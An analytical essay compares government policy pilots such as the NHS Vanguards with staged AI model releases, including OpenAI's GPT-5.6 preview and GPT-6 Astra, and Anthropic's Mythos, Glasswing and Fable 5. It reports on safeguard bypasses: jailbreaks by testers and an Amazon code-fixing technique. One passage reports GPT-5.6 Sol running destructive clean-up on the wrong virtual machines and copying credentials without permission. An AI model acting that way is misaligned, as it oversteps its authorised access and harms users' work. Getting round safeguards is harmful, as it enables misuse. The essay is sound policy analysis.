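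The National Audit Office's *Developing new care models through NHS vanguards* (2018) reports that NHS England originally modelled six waves of vanguards, with about £2.2 billion for new models of care, but then used much of the money to reduce hospital deficits. Only one wave took place, at a cost of £329 million plus £60 million for national support. NHS England never set clear national objectives, which made the programme as a whole hard to judge. It told the auditors that it did not intend to keep measuring the savings.

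The early figures were mixed. In the year to March 2018, emergency admissions were 0.9% higher than in 2014–15 in one of the two main types of Vanguard, 2.6% higher in the other, and 6.3% higher elsewhere. But the total days patients spent in hospital fell by only about 1% in the Vanguards, compared with 2.5% in other areas. An independent statistical analysis later found a small reduction in emergency admissions towards the end of the programme, mostly in the Vanguards that worked with care homes, and no effect on the length of hospital stays.

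About a year into the programme, without waiting for any of this, NHS England made money from a different fund depend partly on whether local areas planned to adopt the new models. Halfway through, it also changed the measure of success. The Vanguards had chosen many of their own goals at the start, but their funding for the final year depended on reducing emergency admissions and shortening hospital stays.

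Checkland and colleagues proposed a six-part framework for judging a programme like this. It separates the running of a pilot, its results and its longer-term effects, and assesses each both as a programme and politically. The political assessment covers whether the pilot shifted power or resources in someone's favour. They applied the framework from the point of view of NHS England.

| | As a programme | Politically |
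|---|---|---|
| Process | Success: all 50 areas were running within months | Showed that the NHS could change quickly, which helped its case for more money |
| Outcomes | Partial success: a small, late fall in emergency admissions | A 2019 national plan cited the fall as proof that the approach worked |
| Effects | Mostly unsuccessful: only the care home model spread | Officials cited the Vanguards in support of later reforms |

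The chart of admissions in the 2019 plan came from an internal evaluation that NHS England had not published. Checkland, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *National Evaluation of the Vanguard New Care Models Programme*, reached much the same overall verdict, but could not tell whether the programme was worth its cost because nobody had kept the necessary records. The programme's political success is harder to establish than the table implies. NHS leaders certainly used the Vanguards to argue for more money, and the government announced a five-year funding deal in 2018, but it might have done so anyway.

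The 2021 paper suggests that once national leaders had declared early on that the approach worked, they had less need for a careful public account of what had gone wrong, and such an account would have been more awkward for them. No overall report of the lessons from the internal evaluation ever appeared.

Most of the Vanguard models did not spread, but money ran short and officials moved on to other plans, so this is not evidence that NHS England tested and rejected them. From 1996 the government piloted Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children. It did not become national policy either, mainly because a new government preferred a minimum wage and tax credits. When a policy is not expanded after a pilot, the pilot may have had as little influence on that decision as one followed immediately by a launch.

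### The case for promotional pilots

Using pilots to promote or refine a policy can be defended. Ettelt (2014) argues in *Let's be honest that pilots are not just about testing* that piloting is a way to bring about change as well as to do research. Somebody has to work out how a new service should operate and win over the people who will provide it, and it is sensible to start in a few willing areas. Ettelt asks only that policymakers make clear whether a pilot is meant to promote a policy or to question it. If they call it a trial of "what works", they should accept a rigorous evaluation, even if the findings are unfavourable.

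In *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots* (2015), Ettelt and Mays turn this into practical guidance. A pilot meant to promote a policy should produce quick feedback for the people running it, and may not need a randomised trial. They also suggest that officials planning an evaluation imagine receiving unfavourable findings and ask themselves whether they would work with them or argue that the research was flawed. If an official can't think of any finding that would change the advice to ministers, the pilot is meant to promote the policy rather than test it, and the official knows this before spending any money on it.

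Jowell would have kept the word "pilot" for genuine tests, while Ettelt would let it cover promotion too, as long as the purpose is clear. Either rule would remove the main objection, which is that the public may think a decision is open when it isn't. But the officials who most need to persuade someone have the least reason to be candid, because a pilot openly described as promotion will impress the Treasury or a sceptical doctor much less than one described as a test.

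### What carries over to AI developers

Campbell's argument applies whenever someone makes a public promise to an audience that will blame them for breaking it. A company that has told customers and investors when to expect a model is in much the same position as Lewis after his conference speech. Staged releases, like government pilots, can have mixed and shifting purposes, as GPT-2's did. A company's partners may join a preview mainly for early access, much as the telehealth managers applied for money and prestige.

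In Germany, regional governments and coalition partners can block a policy, so ministers have to reach agreement early. Britain's more centralised government needs fewer people's consent, and Ettelt thinks it sometimes uses pilots as a substitute for that agreement. An AI company can usually release a model with even less outside consent than a British minister needs, although the release may affect people all over the world. By the same reasoning, the company might have an especially strong motive to seek legitimacy from a trial.

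Other pressures in the English cases came from electoral politics. Members of Parliament, for example, pressed for a pilot that paid teenagers to stay in education to be extended to their own constituencies. Private companies have no exact equivalent of that pressure, and they have no manifestos or opposition party to criticize them for changing their minds. They also cancel and delay products fairly often. A developer may therefore find it easier than a minister to act on a bad result, unless competition puts similar pressure on it.

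These pilots also differ from AI previews in what is at stake. They mostly tested whether a policy did enough good to justify its cost, so a minister who ignored a disappointing result might waste money. An AI preview may be meant to find serious harm, and a developer that ignores a warning of it risks lawsuits and scandal. The developer therefore has a reason to take bad news seriously that ministers in the English cases largely lacked.

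However, the English pilots had stronger outside checks than a company's preview has by default. Academics could publish results that contradicted the prime minister, and public auditors could report that a programme had no clear objectives. If the Department of Health had run the telehealth trial itself and published only the headline figures, Cameron's account of the trial would probably have gone unchallenged. A developer that evaluates its own preview and writes its own summary has that same control over what is published.

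This research doesn't establish how often pilots are for show. The detailed evidence comes from four programmes in one country's health and social care services, and the researchers chose three of them partly because officials were willing to talk. But the four programmes do show that even a well-funded, rigorous trial can run alongside a decision already made.

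## Release plans announced before the preview: GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced the wider release of GPT-5.6 in the same post that opened the limited preview on 26 June 2026, before the preview had produced any results. The minister who promised individual budgets to the whole country also did so before the trial had produced results. OpenAI published two system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, one with the preview and the other with the general release on 9 July. Comparing them gives a fair idea of what changed between the preview and the general release, and some idea of why.

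### How the preview came about

Two White House offices, the cybersecurity office and the science and technology policy office, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A source told Axios they did so because the model's abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Mythos models. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped to release the model widely a "couple of weeks later".

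The preview began with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed the customers, that the government gave feedback on them, and that the list would grow the following week. Late on 7 July, 11 days into the preview, OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model two days later.

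Altman's estimate from before the preview was almost exactly right, so nothing in those 11 days delayed the release by much. This doesn't prove that he had already fixed the date, because a trial with good results would also have ended on time.

### Who could have said no

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who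 would get it early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, although news reports described them as a period before public release. The government would therefore finish its tests before a preview like GPT-5.6's began. Agencies had until 1 August to design this process, so OpenAI and the officials had to improvise in June. The order contains no rule about what should happen if a model does badly in the government's tests.

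The order also does not let agencies require a licence or clearance for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release, which would mean that only OpenAI could have stopped the release.

But OpenAI itself had spoken of a green light from the government, and it had good reason to want one. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and earlier in June the Commerce Department had used one of them, export controls, to force Anthropic to take two models offline. OpenAI could have ignored the White House's request, but it would have risked the same treatment. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing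 regime without consistent rules. Other critics pointed out that it had no published criteria and no way to appeal.

Even if OpenAI was determined to launch GPT-5.6, the preview could have informed the release if officials would have blocked the model after a bad enough result. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model during these weeks, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. But nobody said publicly what a bad enough result would be. In Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*, Altman credits the talks with "many changes" but doesn't describe any. The changes may have been important, or he may have been flattering officials whose goodwill he would need for the next model.

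### What OpenAI said the preview would test

Besides the government's request, OpenAI gave its own reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases. It wrote that no set of benchmarks can cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and that the model was a large step up in ability. This is the usual argument for a trial, because it implies that real use might expose something the tests missed.

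OpenAI set two narrower questions for the preview: whether the safeguards constrained misuse, and whether they interfered with legitimate work. As Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, writes an answer, automated classifiers check the text for signs of misuse in cybersecurity or biology. If they find any, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. If that model judges that the answer breaks the rules, the system withholds it. False alarms therefore delay or block legitimate users. They are especially likely in security work, where defending and attacking a system can look much the same at first.

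OpenAI planned to use the partners' feedback to remove unnecessary blocks and delays, help the safeguards interpret context, and make the product smoother before the wider release. These changes would improve the launch, but OpenAI named no finding that would postpone it. It was more forthcoming about GPT-2 in August 2019, when it at least said that a partner's discovery could change its plans.

The preview partners were about 20 organisations cleared by the government. Their use could trigger plenty of false alarms, so they could mostly tell OpenAI whether the safeguards were too strict. They were unlikely to attempt serious misuse, which left them poorly placed to show that the safeguards were too weak, the finding that might have justified a delay. OpenAI left that testing to red teams, people it asks to attack a model to find its weaknesses, who were to continue for another two weeks.

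### What changed between the two system cards

In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised to publish an updated version at general availability. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later, and much of its text is the same.

| | 26 June card | 9 July card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| Sol's cyber capability | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
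| Success rate of OpenAI's best automated attack on the safeguards | 10% before fixes, 0% after | 10% before fixes, 0% after |
| High-risk cyber test cases the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| High-risk biology test cases it caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Sections on outside tests of the safeguards | None | Four private red teams and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Headline point about blocking legitimate users | None | Stricter safeguards; blocked users can retry with a weaker model |

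The identical rows include OpenAI's automated search for attacks that would work across many kinds of request. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and OpenAI found and fixed the best attack before the preview opened. Its forecasts of how often Sol would break content rules, made by replaying old conversations with the new model, are also identical. The cyber monitoring figures changed slightly in different directions. The system caught slightly more of the risky requests and slightly fewer of the risky answers, which doesn't suggest that safeguards had improved much in two weeks.

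OpenAI did credit some improvements to outside testers who had their own access to the model. The four private red teams started on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview, and continued for over a month. OpenAI adjusted its policies and safeguards as they reported problems, and says that it dealt with all their findings before launch. It doesn't credit any change to the preview partners in the sections on safeguards or in the change log. The dated additions cover other matters. On 3 August, for example, OpenAI added results from a new automated attacker.

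The change most likely to have come from the preview is the new option to retry a blocked request with a less capable model. OpenAI explained that its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and that this could get in legitimate users' way. It had asked the partners about this very problem. However, the option is available in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and the partners had no access to GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT. OpenAI might have planned the option anyway. Still, the lack of any credit to the partners is only weak evidence that OpenAI learned nothing from them, because a system card is a safety report and a company could easily leave out twenty customers' complaints about delays.

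The delay itself seems to have been useful. The private red teams began on 3 June and worked for more than a month, so they were still testing after the preview opened. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, it would have fixed some of the problems they found while the public was already using the model. A two-week delay without any partners would have had the same benefit.

According to the July card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got past Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing and expected further testing to get past them again. OpenAI released the model after working to fix the reported cases.

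This finding was the closest thing to an alarm in the published record. OpenAI's response fits its general view that any model will have some such weaknesses, and that safeguards should make them take a lot of effort to find and hard to exploit at scale. But if OpenAI expects testers to find a weakness in every round, finding one can't count against the release. OpenAI then gets a list of repairs from the tests, but no verdict on whether the safeguards are good enough. It could have required a final round in which the institute found nothing, or needed at least a set number of days of expert work to find anything. Under a rule like that, the same finding would probably have delayed the launch.

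### How OpenAI makes the formal decision

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a policy the company wrote itself, to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework covers severe harm in three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tests each model's abilities and compares them with two thresholds, High and Critical.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

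OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. To rule out a Critical rating, it had Sol spend days looking for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers. Sol found real bugs and built parts of attacks, but never a complete attack. Irregular, a security company, gave Sol 197 challenges based on current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. The UK institute found a larger change from the previous model. Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

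For a model rated High, OpenAI must also judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI then decides. It went through this process separately for each stage of GPT-5.6, and found the safeguards sufficient for the preview in June and for general availability in July.

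The separate July decision is the best evidence that general availability was still undecided after 26 June. The Safety Advisory Group could have advised against it, and the company could have accepted that advice without contradicting anything it had decided in June. However, OpenAI published no standard that an outsider could apply to the decision. It gives no pass mark for its monitoring system, so a reader cannot tell whether 80.6% is good or bad, and it does not state how hard the safeguards must be to defeat. The published account is a summary of the internal report, which OpenAI withheld partly because the details could help attackers. That reason is sensible, but without the full report the public cannot check whether the July decision involved a real argument.

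OpenAI's compliance with the framework is also voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this remains true of most risk management by AI companies. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs or commissions most of the tests, and makes the final decision after hearing from its own advisory group. The UK institute can report that it has defeated the safeguards, but it can't block the model's release. The US government was the only outside body with real power to stop GPT-5.6, and it denied having used that power.

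### Formality or tuning

A sceptic could call the preview a formality. OpenAI announced the wider release before the preview began, named no result that would stop that release, and finished the preview almost exactly when Altman had hoped. The company described the preview as "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it saw the partner stage as a condition of general release. The July card adds no findings from the partners. In Ettelt's terms, this looks like early implementation, with the first twenty customers getting the product two weeks before the rest.

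A more charitable reading is that OpenAI had already gathered the evidence it needed to decide on the launch, and used the preview to tune the product. By 26 June it had rated the model's abilities and fixed the worst attack it could find, and several outside groups had evaluated the model. Apollo Research, a company that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, had found no substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models. After that much testing, two weeks of use by trusted customers were unlikely to change the decision to launch, even if OpenAI was willing to cancel.

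OpenAI's staff had also been using the model before the preview, and this produced more specific safety evidence than anything published about the preview itself. According to OpenAI, seriously unwanted actions were rare when employees used Sol for coding, but more common than with GPT-5.5. In one case, an employee asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those, and it later acknowledged that unsaved work might be lost. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI did not treat these results as a reason to delay the release. It advised users to supervise the model during long coding tasks and promised more research for future models.

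The charitable reading fits the documents better, but it assumes that the evidence was complete by 26 June, when the private red teams still had at least a week of work left. The UK institute's findings on the safeguards also first appeared in the July card, as did its separate tests of whether Sol would sabotage safety research, which found no confirmed case of it doing so unprompted. OpenAI was therefore still receiving evidence relevant to the decision in those two weeks, but from testers rather than the preview's participants.

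The other weakness is that nobody has shown what OpenAI tuned. Mao and Bojinov had the records to estimate the value of tuning at LinkedIn. For GPT-5.6, the only evidence is one plausible change, the retry option, and Altman's remark about "many changes" during the government talks. Even a short list of what the partners reported and what OpenAI did about it would have made the case much stronger.

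Both readings give too little weight to the government. OpenAI ran the preview because officials asked for it, and the people it most needed to persuade were in Washington. For them, the two weeks may have been a genuine test, with time for Commerce Department experts to examine the model and a threat of export controls if they disliked what they found. So the preview could have been a formality as a customer trial but still part of a real negotiation. Smillie reported that Altman told CNBC he was happy for the government to test models as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and that he expected the next model to go much more smoothly.

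### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, was a harder test of the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for the unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety measures.

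By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model. It still planned to release Astra, on certain conditions. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, and planned to extend it later to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its access programme for security work. For ordinary users, it added checks on the model's actions. If the system flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review it, but if a developer's software is running the model directly, the task stops.

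The release began two days later. A limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got Astra first, and OpenAI told paying ChatGPT customers and developers to expect it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, already called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

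The stage for selected organisations was therefore even less open than GPT-5.6's preview. With only days until the wider release, OpenAI would have had trouble collecting the organisations' experiences, let alone acting on them. The restriction on advanced cyber work was more substantial. It let the public use the model without its most dangerous abilities, if the safeguards held, and OpenAI didn't have to choose between releasing everything and nothing.

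Critical, the highest rating in the framework, led to a delay and tighter conditions but did not keep the model from the public. Whether that was the right response depends on how well the new safeguards worked, and GPT-5.6's record against the UK institute is not very reassuring. OpenAI could defend the release by arguing that a rating measures what a model can do without safeguards, while the decision should depend on what users can do with the safeguards in place. This is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend almost entirely on the judgement that safeguards are "sufficient", which is the part of the process with the least precise standard.

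Still, Astra is a clear case of a test result that changed a release. OpenAI announced the bad result within a day, delayed the release, and restricted part of what it had built. It also committed itself publicly before it knew how the problem would turn out, which made it harder to play the result down later. The length of the delay is uncertain because OpenAI had not published an original launch date, but 27 days passed between the announcement and the release. OpenAI's own tests produced the result before any Daybreak organisation had received the model.

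## Release on a condition: from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

OpenAI already planned general availability when it opened GPT-5.6's preview. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, by contrast, it said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It hoped to release other models with similar abilities once it had strong enough safeguards. A condition like this leaves the wider release undecided until someone judges that the developer has met it. The preview can inform that decision only if it produces evidence about whether the safeguards are strong enough, and most of that evidence came from elsewhere.

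### The condition

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The recipients were to use it to find and repair security flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

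Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before it could release the model more widely, but it gave no date for that release. It planned to try new safeguards first on a model in its less capable Opus series, and released that model, Claude Opus 4.7, the following week. Anthropic said that lessons from using the safeguards in practice would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models.

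This was a sensible design because it separated the trial of the safeguards from the trial of the dangerous model. Glasswing's partners had little reason to attack any safeguards. Anyone could use Opus 4.7, including people who would try to misuse it, and a failure there would do less damage. But criminals have less to gain from bypassing a weaker model's safeguards, so they may not try as hard. Failure on Opus 4.7 would have been a clear reason not to rely on the safeguards for a stronger model, but success would have been only modest evidence that they would hold.

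### What Glasswing measured

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

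The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, not from the partners' work. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those serious findings. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, and 62.4% to be both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

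Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It was still early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before publishing a flaw, and the count probably missed some patches. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

These results show how good the model was at finding flaws and how much work that created for the people who had to fix them. They provide very little evidence about whether safeguards would stop a member of the public from using the same model for attacks. If Anthropic had instead required defenders to fix most of the flaws they knew about before the release, 75 patches out of 530 would have been a reason to wait.

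In April, Anthropic had also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and what partners had fixed. The May update came halfway through that period and covered much of this, so Anthropic arguably kept its promise. However, Anthropic called it an initial update and said much more detail would follow, and no fuller report seems to have appeared by the deadline.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the public record about five months into the project. Anthropic had published a ledger of disclosed flaws on 22 May but did not update it for most of the summer. By the time it added more entries, it had 26,153 findings. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for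 the maintainers. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but anyone could repeat the comparison. The discrepancies suggest that Anthropic's record-keeping fell behind its discoveries, which would make it hard to base any decision on the number of repairs.

### The evidence for releasing Fable 5

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The release does not necessarily contradict the May statement. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, but its judgement still changed quickly.

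Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to Glasswing partners on the same day with the cyber safeguards lifted. On most topics, ordinary users get the full model. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

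Most of the published evidence about the cyber safeguards concerned jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's protections. Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour with one method. SC Media reported further jailbreak test figures from the system card.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, about 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on particular, simpler tasks |
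| Private bug bounty, 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 20-hour attempt by 10a Labs to create ransomware, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Unsuccessful |
| Harmful cyber requests from an outside partner, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable 5 complied with none |
| Anthropic's tests of hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the classifiers | Fable 5 made no progress |

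This is decent evidence that casual attackers would fail, but weaker evidence that determined ones would. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took an estimated 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each on average, so most were probably quick or automated. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

None of the results in the table came from Glasswing. The safeguards were new with Fable 5, so partners had not used them during their two months with Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic cited Glasswing mainly to show how much good the models could do. The partners' work may have taught Anthropic what legitimate security requests look like, which would help a classifier avoid false alarms, but Anthropic did not report any such lesson. It also did not say in the post what it had learned from the safeguards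 on Opus 4.7, although that trial was supposed to inform this decision. It mentioned Opus 4.7 mostly as a comparison, reporting that its outside partner had found Fable 5's safeguards more robust.

### Who judged the condition met

Anthropic itself judged whether its condition had been met, and neither announcement gave a numerical threshold for the safeguards. In April it said that it needed to make progress on them, and in June it said they were "now robust enough for a general release". Its stated aim was to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale. Another company could apply that aim to the same tests and reach a different conclusion about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough.

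According to the model's system card (Anthropic, 2026), the company's experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model changes the company's risk assessment. Outside testers contribute to launch decisions but do not make them.

The card's thresholds concern what a model can do. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It then restricted Fable 5 as if the risk were serious, blocking almost all biology questions. That seems right for a close call, but the release decision again depended on safeguards with no published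 pass mark.

The condition did have some effect. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for two months and had promised no release date, so it could have waited longer without breaking its word. In Campbell's terms, it had put itself in the position of an experimental administrator. The condition also changed the product, since the public version routes its most dangerous work to a weaker model.

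Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". When it could not yet separate harmful requests from harmless ones, it blocked both and launched. For most users this was probably better than a delay. But it means Anthropic had several possible responses to poor test results, and blocking more requests was the easiest for the company. Anthropic never said what result would have made it hold the model back.

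### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 was available for three days. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the public version and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on an unrelated call with White House officials on 11 June. The officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw its models.

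Just after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m., including the defenders Mythos 5 was meant for. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

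The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. After further tests, it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company warned that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

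Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as well as to the jailbreak. One told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denied this. According to the privacy association IAPP, another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release beforehand.

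The government may also have had a second motive for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected it to worries that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan describe a dispute over a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had added to its list of partners, and cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. If these reports are right, Amazon's finding may have been more the trigger for the order than the reason for it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

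Anthropic has the stronger published case on the technical question, although it supplied nearly all of the evidence itself. The officials' reaction is easier to understand given that Anthropic had been saying publicly since April that these abilities were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and a major partner had now apparently got past those safeguards.

For a staged release, the timing of Amazon's finding matters more than who was right about it. Amazon had been in the limited preview for two months, but it found the problem after general availability. If Anthropic had given its partners the version with safeguards a week or two before the launch, Amazon might have reported the same thing while Anthropic could still respond quietly. It might also have reported nothing, since testers had already spent thousands of hours on the safeguards.

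### The return on 1 July

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when the government forced Fable 5 offline. The new classifier also blocks something Anthropic considered routine defensive work. The returning model was therefore probably not much safer than the one Anthropic had withdrawn.

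Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained which changes or assurances persuaded officials. Besides the classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises would matter more for the next model than for Fable 5, and they may have influenced officials as much as the classifier did. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because the administration's own executive order ruled out compulsory approval.

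Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix some code requires no special knowledge. A scale like this could have supplied the threshold that the release lacked, if Anthropic had agreed in advance to delay a launch over a jailbreak above a certain score. But the proposal deals mainly with responding to jailbreaks after a model is released. Anthropic adopted some of its language, and reported in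 a later system card that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### Loosening the biology safeguards

Fable 5's release was in one sense still incomplete after July, because people could not use most of its abilities in biology. On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model.

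To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be used for harm. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

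Anthropic staged this release by subject. The public got the model in June and more of its abilities in August, after Anthropic had done further work on the risk that had led it to withhold them. This fits a conditional release better than Glasswing did, since Anthropic tested the safeguard it was about to relax. But the announcement gives a figure only for the benefit, an 85% fall in diverted requests. An outsider would also want to know how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses compared with the old one.

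### How long a head start defenders needed

Besides waiting for safeguards, Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt and colleagues, works out how long such a head start should last, with Mythos Preview as its main example.

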